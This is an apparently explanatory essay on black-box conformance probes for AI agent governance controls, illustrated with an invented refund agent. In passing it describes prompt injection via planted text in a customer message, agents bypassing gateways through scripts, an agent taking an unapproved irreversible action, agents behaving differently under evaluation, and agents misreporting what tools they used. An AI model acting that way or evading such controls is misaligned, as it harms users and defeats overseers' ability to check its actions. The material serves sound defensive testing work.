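# Conformance probes for AI agent governance controls: what a passing result can and cannot establish

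## What governance controls and conformance probes are

An AI agent system is a language model together with the software, tools, credentials and services through which it acts. Organisations already let such systems answer customers and change production code. Because a language model's output is hard to predict, they add governance controls, which limit, record or stop what an agent does regardless of what the model outputs. Examples include a spending limit in a payment server and a log that the agent cannot edit. A conformance probe is a repeatable test of whether such a control meets one stated requirement. A tester gives the running system a chosen input and checks its externally observable behaviour against that requirement.

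### From a proposed action to an effect

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe an agent as a loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools available to it and observes the outcome, and then the loop starts again. The model itself only produces output, mostly text. The harness, which is the software around the model, passes it context, turns its output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. (Reid and colleagues give the separate name "scaffold" to the software that supplies tools and memory. The distinction matters little for testing a control, and "harness" can cover both.)

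In an invented example, a shop runs a refund agent that acts for two customer service employees, Ana and Ben. The agent has a refund tool, and the shop's rule is that no single refund may exceed 100 euros. A customer writes that a 60-euro kettle arrived cracked, and Ana tells the agent to deal with it. The harness assembles the context from Ana's request, the customer's message, the order record and a description of the refund tool. The model returns a proposed call to that tool, with the order number and the amount. The proposal is only text at this point, and no money has moved.

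The harness then adds a credential and sends the call to a gateway, a service between the agent and its tools that can check or block calls. The gateway forwards the call to the tool server, the program that performs the refund. The tool server instructs the shop's payment provider, which pays the customer. That payment is the effect, meaning an externally visible action that no one can withdraw any longer. The result returns to the harness, and the model either proposes another step or writes Ana a closing message. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that an agent may repeat this loop several times to fetch tools and data. One sentence from Ana can therefore set off many calls.

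Where a control sits matters because an agent's actions have effects. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, reported on an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they had requested. The user had not explicitly approved that step, and the agent could not reverse it. A check that runs after such an action only records the damage. An enforcement point is a component that allows or refuses an action before its effect occurs. In the shop, both the gateway and the tool server could serve as one. An action path is any route by which an agent's decision can reach an effect, and each enforcement point protects only the paths that pass through it. If the harness also lets the model run shell commands, a script might contact the payment provider directly, bypassing the gateway.

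The shop could instead write "never refund more than 100 euros" into the model's standing instructions. That may well reduce excessive proposals, but it is not a governance control, because it depends on the model's output to hold. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six government cyber-security agencies, illustrates this with an agent that has broad write access. A prompt tells the agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow both.

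### Six requirements

A tester can check a control only after someone has stated it as a claim that could be false. Six such claims cover the refund agent's controls.

| Control | Requirement for the refund agent | One way it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Identity propagation | Every refund call that reaches the tool server carries the verified identity of the employee for whom the agent is acting, and of the agent itself. | Ana's and Ben's refunds both arrive under one shared account. |
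| Audit separation | Components that the agent cannot alter make and keep the record of every attempted refund. | The harness writes the log to a file that the agent can edit. |
| Server-side authorization | The tool server refuses every refund above 100 euros, whatever the model or the harness sends. | Only the harness checks the amount, and a direct call for 150 euros succeeds. |
| Replayability | From the stored records of any past refund, a reviewer can reconstruct, in order, the inputs, proposed calls and results that led to it. | The log holds the amount and the time but not the customer's message. |
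| Kill switch | After an operator triggers the stop, no refund takes effect beyond a time fixed in advance. | The chat window closes, and a queued refund goes through a minute later. |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Instructions planted in text that the agent reads never cause a refund outside what Ana or Ben requested. | A line hidden in a customer's message produces a second refund. |

Identity propagation concerns the principal, the person, agent or service on whose authority a request is made. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how people commonly give their own credentials to agents, so nobody can establish afterwards who did what. A second danger is that if the tool server receives only the identity of a powerful agent account, an employee with few rights can use the agent to do things they could not do directly.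 Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

With server-side authorization, the component that performs an action decides whether to allow it at the moment of the action. The six agencies describe a support system, similar to the shop's, in which an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component. The agent keeps relying on authorization decisions that the system made at start-up and stored, and the attacker reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking authorization on each request might have stopped this.

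Audit separation requires that a component separate from the agent observe the call itself and record what it observed, and that the agent be unable to change or delete the record. A system can fail either requirement. Suppose the gateway stores a log on a machine the agent cannot reach, but copies into it whatever explanation the model supplies, such as "Ana approved this refund". The agent cannot alter the entry, but the system fails the first requirement because the agent supplied the content.

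Replayability, as stated in the table, does not require a second run to give the same refund. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, because the model's output is partly random and its context or surroundings may have changed. A reviewer can still reconstruct the first run if the records are complete.

The requirement in the last row of the table, which concerns prompt injection, depends on the model more than the other five do, and a tester should expect to find it false more often. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in material that an agent will read, so that the model treats them as if they came from its user. A payment server can compare an amount with a limit by ordinary arithmetic, but no equally simple rule distinguishes a customer's complaint from a command. The six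 agencies recommend filters for malicious instructions and say that input controls in general can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

### Who asks for these controls

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May. CISA wrote it with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber-security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and that a central decision point verify identity and authorization for every request. They also recommend that agents run without write access to logs, that a human review any request to delete audit records, and that operators be able to interrupt a running task. They are less specific about replay, asking for comprehensive logs that make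 decisions and actions traceable. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which arguably excludes an agent that pays out money.

NIST runs the other main effort through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. In a February concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside enterprises. The project would cover how agents are identified and authorized, how users delegate authority to them, and logging. Booth and colleagues also ask for comment on how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and how to limit the harm after a prompt injection. They say little about stopping a running agent beyond revoking its identity and keys.

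More than 600 responses came in, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. On 27 October Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post with three co-authors, set out the principles that grew out of them. By Biometric Update's account the tenets keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and require a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter. NIST concedes that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the status as soliciting comments, and the practice guide with worked implementations has yet to appear. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order of September 2026.)

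Neither the guidance nor the concept paper contains a test with a pass criterion that the shop could run on its refund agent. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern information systems, asks what minimum evidence an organisation should require before it approves an agent for production. It suggests starting with a few testable expectations.

### Conformance, security and behaviour

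Black-box testing means judging a system by its inputs and externally visible behaviour, without reading its source code. For example, a tester could request a refund of 150 euros and then check the payment provider's ledger for a payout. The agent's message that it declined the refund is much weaker evidence, since a model can produce that message whether or not the refund was paid. Black-box testing suits agent systems because the shop may not own the code for the model, gateway and tool server, which can come from three different vendors. The tester can also rerun the same probe after any vendor ships an update. However, if no payout occurred, the test doesn't show which component prevented it.

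A conformance probe tests whether the system meets a stated requirement, whereas security testing starts from an attacker's goal. An attacker who wants 150 euros from the shop can request two refunds of 75 euros on the same order instead of one of 150, and the tool server can allow both while still meeting its requirement. The remedy is a better requirement, perhaps a limit per order, which a new probe can then check.

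Behavioural evaluation measures what the model tends to do over many tasks, such as how often, across a thousand customer messages, it proposes a refund that the shop's policy does not support. A good score is weak evidence of enforcement, because a model that never proposes more than 100 euros looks perfect even if the tool server has no limit. Conversely, ISACA describes an agent with permission to draft replies to support tickets that pulls purchase histories, cross-references billing and searches the complaint logs, all with valid credentials. Every access control in that example could pass its probe, even though nobody had approved the behaviour.

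The six agencies likewise give separate advice on evaluation and on red teaming, in which testers look for loopholes as an adversary would. They acknowledge that current evaluation results can shift with small changes of wording, and that the tests only partly capture real deployment. They also warn that agents may behave differently while under evaluation. A conformance probe can avoid that last problem when the control sits outside the model, because the tester can send the 150-euro call straight to the tool server without involving a model. A probe of resistance to prompt injection can't avoid it, because the model has to read the planted text.

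### Why a failure and a pass carry different weight

The tool server must refuse every request above 100 euros. The shop's claim to enforce this limit is universal, so one counterexample refutes it. If a tester requests 150 euros and the payout appears in the ledger, the claim is false, however many earlier requests the server refused. This holds only if the run is valid. A payout made while an engineer had switched the limit off for maintenance, for example, would not show that the limit fails in normal operation.

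A pass supports the claim only for what the tester tried. A refusal shows that the server turned down a 150-euro refund for Ana, through the gateway, in that configuration and on that day. It would probably have turned down 151 euros too, since ordinary code compares the amount with a limit. But that inference depends on an assumption about code the probe did not examine, and the assumption becomes weaker as the new case differs more from the tested one. It is weaker for a refund in another currency or a batch request that covers ten orders. The pass gives no support for claims about a script that reaches the payment provider without going through the gateway or the tool server, or about a production server on which somebody has set the limit to 1,000.

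## How a probe is built and what its verdict means

A probe is informative only if it could have failed. The example at each step will be a shop's requirement that it pay no refund above 100 euros. A refused request for 150 euros is weak evidence that the limit works if an expired password would have stopped any request, or if the tester was reading the wrong ledger. Most of the work of building a probe is ruling out such explanations before the run.

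### Requirement and predicate

This requirement concerns the payment, so it holds as long as no such refund goes out, whichever component stops it. The wording leaves unclear whether a refund of exactly 100.00 euros is allowed, whether the provider has "paid" when it reserves the money or only when it captures it, and how long the tester must wait before concluding that no payout is coming.

The tester answers these questions by writing a predicate, a condition that is either true or false of any set of observations. For the shop it might read:

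> A violation has occurred if, within 24 hours of the request, the test account's ledger shows a captured payout of more than 100.00 euros.

The probe uses a 24-hour window because the shop's provider sends queued payouts overnight. The test account is part of the fixture, the set of accounts, data, tools, configuration and model version that the tester sets up for the run. Nothing else happens in that account, so the tester can count every large payout in it. Searching only for the order number would miss a payout that the tool server booked to a different order.

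The tester fixes the predicate before the run because results are easy to explain away afterwards. A tester could dismiss a payout of 100.40 euros as a rounding error, or one that arrives the next morning as a leftover from another test. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1994), the general part of the standard ISO/IEC 9646 on testing communication protocols, calls for test case specifications complete enough to give an unambiguous verdict for every outcome a tester might observe.

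### The stimulus, with or without the model

The stimulus is the input that should produce a violation if the control is missing, in this case a refund call for 150 euros. Everything else about the call should be valid, so that the limit is the only reason to refuse it. For example, the order should be worth at least 150 euros, and Ana's credential should be current.

Testing only 150 euros is not enough, because a server with its limit mistakenly set to 120 euros would also refuse that amount. A second call for 100.01 euros catches that mistake, and a call for exactly 100.00 euros, the most the shop allows, catches a server that wrongly refuses purchases at the limit.

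It is better to send the tool call directly than to have Ana ask the agent for the 150 euros. The model might decline, propose 100 euros or ask for a photo of the kettle, and then no call above the limit would reach the gateway and the run would not test the limit. To send the call directly, a small program builds it in the format that the harness uses, attaches the same credentials and sends it to the gateway. The call is then identical every time, which helps with what ISO/IEC 9646 calls repeatability, meaning that repeated runs under the same conditions lead to the same verdict.

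A call to the gateway tests the gateway and the tool server together. If the gateway refuses the call, the tool server never receives it, so a tester has to call the tool server directly to find out whether it enforces the limit.

Direct calls leave out the harness and the model, so they can't test requirements about those parts. To test whether the harness attaches Ana's identity to a call, the tester can replace the model with a stub, a program that always returns the same proposed call, and let the harness process that call. Testing resistance to prompt injection requires the real model and, since its output varies, many runs.

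### Observing the effect

In ISO/IEC 9646, a "point of control and observation" is a place in the test environment where the tester controls and observes events. In the refund probe, the tester controls the input at the gateway and observes the result in the payment provider's ledger. The tester could also observe at several points in between, but a clean result at any one of them would not rule out every failure.

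| Where the tester looks | What a clean reading leaves open |
|---|---|
| The agent's closing message | The model can write that it declined the refund after a call that succeeded. |
| The harness log | A script that the agent started may have made a call outside the harness. |
| The tool server's response | The server can return a timeout error after it has already instructed the provider. |
| The provider's ledger | The tester doesn't learn which component stopped the refund, and sees nothing that went out through another provider. |

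This requirement is about payment, so the ledger is the best place to judge it. The tool server's response is still worth keeping because it may include the reason for a refusal.

An agent's own account of its actions is weak evidence even if nobody is trying to deceive the tester. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent calls a tracing command to record which requirement each changed file serves. Madatha calls this an honour-system component because an agent influenced by planted instructions can edit a file without making the call. The system therefore compares the agent's record with the list of changed files from version control and flags any file the agent did not register. This comparison works because the version control list doesn't come from the agent, but the system flags the file only after the edit.

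Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) shows how much depends on what the tester can see. The post presents AgentTrust, an open-source tool that checks whether an agent stays within its declared capabilities. In the Agent2Agent protocol, agents publish those capabilities on a card, which other agents use to decide where to send work. AgentTrust generates questions from the card. For example, it asks a weather agent about the weather in Paris, which is within scope, and asks it to schedule a meeting, which is not. It also asks near-miss questions, such as how much snow Boston got last winter, which is about weather but not current conditions.

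In Red Hat's terms, a tester with black-box access sees only the question and the reply, and a second language model rates the reply for compliance from 0 to 1. A tester with white-box access can also read a runtime trace of the tools the agent invoked. Red Hat describes an agent that receives an out-of-scope request, invokes a tool its card doesn't list, and then refuses, saying it can only help with weather. The reply alone earns a high score, but with the trace, AgentTrust sets the agent's entire trust score to zero. An agent may also give a plausible answer about the weather in Tokyo while the trace contains no tool call, which means the answer came from the model's training and not from a live source.

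Red Hat acknowledges that the judging model may fail in the same ways as the agent it judges, and that AgentTrust so far covers only single-turn exchanges. Red Hat also says that violations cluster around near-miss questions, but its post gives no counts.

Red Hat's account of black-box testing is narrower than it needs to be for the shop, because the payment ledger lies outside the agent and the tester can read it even if the vendor withholds every trace. A trace can't replace the ledger, because a call for 150 euros in the trace shows only that the agent attempted the refund. The tool server may still have refused it.

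### The oracle, the known-good run and the known-bad run

An oracle is the rule that turns observations into a verdict. If the ledger shows a payout above 100 euros while the limit was switched on, the oracle returns a fail. If the ledger shows no payout, the limit may have worked, but the call may also never have arrived, or the ledger export may have been empty. Two further runs distinguish these cases.

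A known-good run sends the intact system a request that the requirement allows, using the same route and credentials. The tester requests 60 euros, and the provider must pay it. If no payout appears, either the system refuses everything or the tester can't see payouts, so the missing 150-euro payout is not evidence that the control works. The request should use a new order because an earlier refund may change how the server treats a later one. Under ISO/IEC 9646, each test case similarly starts and ends in a stable state so that a tester can run it in isolation.

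For a known-bad run, the tester disables or breaks the control and repeats the original stimulus. In a separate copy of the fixture, the shop switches the limit off and sends the 150-euro call again. The payout must now appear, and the probe must report a failure.

| Run | Limit | Request | Required in the ledger | If the ledger differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-good | 100 euros | 60 euros | A payout of 60 euros | The route or the reading of the ledger is broken. |
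| Known-bad | Off | 150 euros | A payout of 150 euros | The probe cannot detect this violation. |
| Probe | 100 euros | 150 euros | No payout above 100 euros | The requirement is false. |

The known-bad run can give an unexpected result. The provider's test environment may have its own cap of 100 euros, in which case the shop's limit has never taken effect, or the program that reads the ledger may be reading the wrong column. The tester should change only the limit between the two runs, because if the credential changes too, either change could explain a different result.

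How the tester breaks the control also matters. Switching the limit off shows that the probe notices a missing limit. If the tester instead sets the limit wrongly to 120 euros, the control still blocks the 150-euro call, so that call alone doesn't reveal the error. Madatha reports that in tests of that system, the controls caught all 10 tampered files, all 15 tool declarations with excessive permissions and all 20 forbidden command strings and paths. Madatha stresses that these results show only that hand-written detectors match inputs built for them to detect, and do not measure effectiveness in the field. Likewise, a known-bad run shows only that the probe finds the fault the tester thought of.

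### Four verdicts

ISO/IEC define three verdicts. A test fails if the outcome demonstrates nonconformance with the requirement under test or contains an event that breaks another requirement of the specification. It passes if the outcome gives evidence of conformance and the tester detected no such event. It is inconclusive if neither a pass nor a fail can be given. *Testing, Interoperability and Technical Quality*, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, lists the same three verdicts.

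A test can also fail because the system breaks a requirement the test wasn't meant to check. Suppose that, in a test of the refund limit, the tool server refuses the 150 euro refund but pays the permitted 60 euro refund twice. If the shop's specification also forbids duplicate refunds, the test can't pass.

*Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) reports "no violation observed", rather than a pass, for a run in which an authorized action succeeded at the boundary and the probe produced no violating effect under the tested version and configuration.

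A probe can't run if the system lacks the feature it tests. For example, a probe that sends a batch of ten orders can't run if the shop has no batch refunds. Under ISO/IEC 9646, the supplier fills in a statement of the product's capabilities before testing begins, and the tester skips tests for optional capabilities marked as absent. The separate verdict "unsupported" comes from operating system testing. GNU's *Output States*, a page in the manual of the DejaGnu test framework, applies it to a test that depends on a conditionally available feature missing from the test environment.

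"Unsupported" should apply only to optional features. Under ISO/IEC 9646, the tester checks every mandatory capability, whatever the supplier states about the optional ones. If the shop's policy requires a kill switch and the agent has none, the verdict is a fail. Otherwise a vendor could avoid failing by leaving out the control.

A probe that didn't run still needs an entry in the results. According to GNU, the POSIX standard for test frameworks requires a result code for every assertion, and a tester may not drop a test from the output. When a result is inconclusive, somebody should find out what went wrong and run the probe again. If the organization counts inconclusive results as passes, its score will rise when a broken ledger connection keeps a probe from reaching a verdict.

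### Testing the oracle with fixed records

The oracle is usually a program, and it can be wrong too. A tester can check it without running an agent by giving it stored records for which the right answer is known. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, 2026) describes a method for doing this. It is an Internet-Draft that Mih submitted in July as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The draft has no formal standing as a standard and expires in February 2027. Its tests apply to the software that verifies records of what agents did, not to the agents themselves.

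The basic unit is a conformance vector, which pairs an exact sequence of input bytes with its expected result. Mih uses two invented records as an example. The permission record names agent-7 and contains the word "granted". The action record names the same agent, gives the outcome as "completed", and identifies the permission record by its digest, a short fingerprint computed from that record's contents.

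In the positive vector, everything matches, and the verifier must accept. In the negative vector, the digest belongs to a different permission record, so the verifier must not accept and must attribute the result to the digest check. In the must-fail vector, the permission record contains the word "approved", which is not on the format's list of permitted words. The verifier must then refuse, which means reporting the defect and reaching no conclusion about the records.

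Mih distinguishes refusal from a mismatch, in which the verifier does produce a conclusion but not the expected one. Suppose the shop's audit program encounters the unknown word "approved" and treats it as "denied". The program doesn't accept the refund, so it would pass a test that checked only for non-acceptance. Yet it has drawn a conclusion from a word it cannot interpret, and it may treat the next unknown word as an approval. Mih notes that a suite that checks only for mismatches would pass a verifier that never refuses anything.

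A verifier can also refuse a record for the wrong reason. In Mih's example, the tester therefore changes "approved" back to "granted" and nothing else, and the verifier must then accept the record. (Under the draft's general rule, the verifier flips "to failure" on the altered record, but in the worked example it flips to acceptance, which makes more sense when the tester has just removed the defect.) As in the known-bad run, the tester changes one condition and checks that the result changes with it.

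Mih also wants a second, independent implementation to run the same vectors. Any disagreement needs an explanation, and so does agreement where a stated rule should have led to different results. The draft reports a trial in which two independently written programs agreed on only a minority of the shared vectors. Declared rules explained most of the divergences, and the rest came from a precondition neither side had stated.

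The shop can apply the method to its own oracle with three saved ledger files. The first contains a 60-euro payout and should produce a pass, and the second contains a 150-euro payout and should produce a fail. The third lost its amount column in the export, so the oracle should reject it and the probe should be inconclusive. An oracle that treats the missing column as "no large payouts" would report a pass every day, whatever the shop paid out.

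### The logical form of a requirement

The refund probe checks for one forbidden event. Other requirements have a different logical form, which determines what would refute them.

| Form | Example | Enough to refute it | What clean runs show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden event | The shop pays no refund above 100 euros. | One such payout | No such payout occurred while the tester was watching. |
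| Deadline | The tool server answers each refund call within 5 seconds. | One call without an answer after 5 seconds | Those calls met the deadline. |
| Comparison of runs | Ben's private notes make no difference to the replies Ana gets. | Two runs that differ only in Ben's notes and give Ana different replies, if the system is deterministic | The pairs tried showed no difference. |
| All inputs | Every refund call, in every format, carries a verified identity. | One call without it | The inputs tried carried it. |

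Computer scientists describe a run as a trace, the sequence of states a system passes through, and a system as the set T of all traces it can produce. A requirement on individual runs is a set P of permitted traces, and the system meets it if every trace it can produce is permitted (T ⊆ P). *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls such a requirement a trace property. One of its examples is access control, which requires every operation to be consistent with the rights of whoever requested it. The refund limit is also a trace property.

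Trace properties include safety properties, which forbid something bad, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happen. The difference matters to a tester because every test ends. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) note in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* that a finite beginning of a run can always falsify a safety property but never a liveness property. If the shop requires only that the tool server answer every call eventually, no probe can show a violation, because the answer might still come after the probe ends.

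A deadline fixes this. Henzinger (1992) points out in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a requirement to respond within a certain time has many characteristics of a safety property. If the deadline is five seconds, the requirement is false once five seconds pass without an answer, while an answer after three seconds shows that this call met it. A kill switch requirement is slightly different, because it forbids refunds after a stop time. One late refund refutes it, but a queued refund could still go out after the tester stops watching. The tester has to find out how long the system can hold a refund in a queue and set the observation period accordingly.

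#### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements can be checked only by comparing runs. Suppose Ben keeps private notes about a customer, and the shop requires that the notes not affect what Ana sees. The reply she sees may look ordinary even if the notes affected it, so the tester has to change the notes, repeat the run and compare the two replies.

Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty. Formally, it is a set of sets of traces, and a system meets it if the set of all the system's traces is a member. Their main example is noninterference, which requires that removing the commands of users with access to secrets not change what other users observe. Another example is a limit on the mean response time over all executions. One slow response doesn't by itself violate this limit, because the mean depends on all the other response times too.

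A language model can give Ana different replies to identical inputs, so a difference between two runs doesn't show that Ben's notes caused it. The tester can replace the model with a stub and compare how the rest of the system behaves, or run each version many times and compare how often each kind of reply occurs, which gives a statistical answer.

Testing can't refute one form of noninterference for systems with random behaviour. This form requires that for any two possible runs, there is another possible run with the secret inputs of one and the publicly visible events of the other. A tester who never sees that run can't conclude that it is impossible, because it may not have happened yet.

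A canary is a unique, harmless marker, such as an invented order code that exists only in Ben's notes. It sometimes makes the comparison unnecessary, because a single run shows a leak if the code appears in Ana's reply. If the code doesn't appear, the model may still have leaked the notes by paraphrasing them.

#### Claims over all inputs

The refund limit, like most of the other requirements, also has to hold for every input. A test can establish this only if there are finitely many relevant inputs and the tester tries them all. There are 100,000 amounts from 0.01 to 1,000.00 euros, and a program could send each one. With 30 currencies and ten possible order states, the number of inputs rises to 30 million, and varying the call format or account history would increase it further.

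According to ISO/IEC 9646, exhaustive testing is impractical for most protocols, and testing can detect errors but not their absence. Testers therefore choose a few inputs from each group that the code probably treats alike, along with the values at the boundaries. They will probably miss a branch that only one unusual input triggers. Testers can also draw inputs at random, which lets them quantify how common violations could be.

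### Zero violations in n trials

Suppose the shop tests resistance to prompt injection with n customer messages that contain planted instructions. Each message is a fresh random draw from a defined pool, and the agent processes it with the real model. Let p be the probability that such a trial produces a refund nobody requested. If none of the n trials produces one, the shop can still ask how large p might be.

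The probability that one trial shows no violation is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the probability that all n show none is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a completely clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is roughly 1 − 3/n for large n. The bound is therefore about 3/n.

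For n = 60, the exact formula gives 4.9% and 3/n gives 5%. For n = 300, both give about 1%. The shop needs 2,995 clean trials to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

An agent that passes 300 out of 300 trials could still have a trueviolation rate of 1%, which would mean about 20 unrequested refunds in 2,000 messages like those in the pool. In a test of only 60 trials, an agent with that rate would show no violations about 55% of the time. The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure, not the probability that p lies below the bound. If the true rate is higher than 4.9%, fewer than one in twenty 60-trial tests will show no violations.

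Only conclusive trials count towards n. If the ledger connection failed in 40 of the 300 runs, n is at most 260 and the bound rises to about 1.1%. This bound also assumes the failures were unrelated to the outcome, which is doubtful if the connection tends to time out when the provider is processing a refund.

The 300 trials may not be independent. The tester may have written ten messages and made 30 small variations of each. If the basic message largely determines whether the attack works, there are closer to ten independent trials than 300, and with n = 10 the bound is 26%. Trials can also affect each other through shared state. If the first suspicious message makes the tool server lock Ana's account, the other 299 trials test the lock. Repeating the same 150-euro call to a tool server that follows a fixed rule adds almost no information, since the server will respond the same way each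 time.

The bound is also invalid if the shop adjusts the agent after every violation, reruns the same messages and reports only the final clean round, because by then it has fitted the agent to the test. Even a valid bound doesn't limit how often an attacker can succeed, because p describes only messages drawn from the tester's pool. An attacker can keep trying new messages until one works and then send that one a thousand times.

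## Probing identity propagation and server-side authorization

The shop's tool server can't check whether Ana may refund an order unless the request shows that it comes from her. Identity propagation supplies that information and server-side authorization uses it, so it makes sense to probe the two controls together. They can still fail separately, because the server may receive Ana's identity and ignore it, or apply a strict rule to the wrong person.

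### How a request carries two identities

When Ana logs in, the shop's authorization server issues an access token for her session. The token is a signed record that a program presents with each request. Its fields, called claims, specify the user, the server that should accept the token (the audience) and the expiry time. Many such systems follow OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without the user's password.

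If the refund agent reuses Ana's token, the tool server can't distinguish the agent from Ana. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines an exchange that can preserve both identities. The harness sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents Ana, and an actor token, which represents the agent that will act for her. The authorization server validates both and can return a composite token, with Ana in the `sub` claim and the agent in the `act` claim. The harness then presents the composite token to the tool server.

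Jones and colleagues call this delegation. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only Ana, and the tool server treats the agent as if it were her. Delegation requires an actor token in the request, but including one doesn't guarantee delegation, because the standard lets the authorization server decide whether to issue a composite token. The tester therefore has to inspect the token that arrives at the tool server.

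The refund agent might also pass the job to a second agent that specialises in payouts. After another exchange, the token could contain these claims:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "refund-tool-server",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payout-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the nested one identifies the agent that acted before it. Under RFC 8693, the tool server must base its access decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are included for information, so an auditor can use them, but the server can't refuse a request because of them.

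RFC 8693 has no interoperable rules for preserving and validating a delegation path across several token exchanges, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. Two vendors can both follow the standard and still lose the refund agent's identity between their products.

The main IETF effort on agents tries to combine existing standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) puts the user in the `sub` claim and the agent in the `client_id` claim, and requires the receiving server to use both when it decides on access. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has since adopted the draft, and the work continues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims (AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System).

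*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies the agent in the `act` claim, as RFC 8693 does. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) states that existing specifications don't define one consistent way to represent a delegated actor. The choice of claim matters after a second token exchange. In RFC 8693, `client_id` identifies the program that requested the token. If the tool server exchanges the agent's token for one that an internal payout service accepts, `client_id` may identify the tool server, and the agent appears only in `act`, if at all. The tester's predicate therefore has to specify which claim should identify the agent.

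### How the employee disappears

The easiest set-up skips the exchange. The harness checks that Ana has logged in, then calls the tool server with a single key it uses for everyone. The tool server receives every request from the same service account, whether Ana or Ben made it, so it can't give them different rights or log who asked. The shared account also creates the confused deputy problem. Even if only Ben is allowed to refund business customers, Ana can do so through the agent.

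Adding a field such as "employee: ana" to the call doesn't fix this. Anyone with the key can enter any name, and if the model fills in the field, a customer's message might influence it. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity, partly because they convey no identity and are hard to replace. They also forbid giving the language model access to credentials. Microsoft describes an internal agent that calls a private order server for employees, and writes that the agent can't run as a service account or a managed identity (an account that the cloud platform maintains for software).

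A token can also identify the wrong employee. Liu and colleagues require `sub` to contain the user's identifier at the server that receives the request, which may differ from the identifier in the agent's system. Suppose Ana is number 17 in the chat system and 42 in the refund system, and Ben's numbers are the reverse. If a harness copies Ana's chat number into the token, the refund system will treat her as Ben. A tester can create accounts with swapped numbers to expose this mistake. With unrelated numbers, it would more likely cause an "unknown user" error, which is easy to dismiss as a set-up problem.

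### Two employees, two agents and two orders

Suppose the shop assigns each order to one employee, and only that employee may read or refund it. Ana has an order for a kettle and Ben has one for a toaster, each worth 60 euros. The shop also runs a status agent, which may read orders but not refund them. For each combination of employee, agent and order, the tester has the agent read the order and then request a 60-euro refund.

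| Employee | Agent | Order | Read | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refund agent | Kettle | Allow | Pay |
| Ana | Refund agent | Toaster | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ana | Status agent | Kettle | Allow | Refuse |
| Ana | Status agent | Toaster | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ben | Refund agent | Kettle | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ben | Refund agent | Toaster | Allow | Pay |
| Ben | Status agent | Kettle | Refuse | Refuse |
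| Ben | Status agent | Toaster | Allow | Refuse |

A stub replaces the model. The status agent's harness probably has no refund tool. In that case, the tester sends the refund call directly to the tool server, using the token the harness obtained. Every run starts with a fresh copy of the order.

Each employee has at least one permitted call through each agent, so a refusal elsewhere in the table can't be due to a credential that never works. Different faults also produce different patterns of results. If the server ignores the employee, Ana can refund the toaster. If it ignores the agent, the status agent can refund the kettle for her. A harness that keeps reusing the first token it receives will make Ben's calls as Ana, so he can refund the kettle but not the toaster. That fault appears only if both employees use the same running harness, so the tester should alternate their calls and also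 send some at the same time.

The last two columns test authorization, so the oracle for identity propagation does not use them. It compares the employee and agent in each row with the identities that the tool server received and verified. Those identities must come from a record made at the tool server after the signature check, because the harness log shows only what the harness sent. Refused calls must carry the right identities too. The payment provider comes later in the path but receives only the shop's merchant account, so the tool server is the last place where Ana and Ben can be told apart.

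Both checks are necessary. A harness might apply the whole table itself and then use a shared account for the calls it permits. If all the calls go through the harness, every result in the last two columns will be correct, but the tool server will receive the shared account's identity instead of the requester's. A server can also record Ana and the status agent correctly and then pay the refund anyway.

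### A sub-agent and a delayed job

The table covers one agent at a time. To test a handoff between agents, the tester has the refund agent pass Ana's kettle refund to the payout agent. The tool server should receive Ana as the user, the payout agent as the current actor and the refund agent as the earlier actor. A natural mistake is to treat the refund agent as the payout agent's user, which puts an agent in `sub` and loses Ana's identity.

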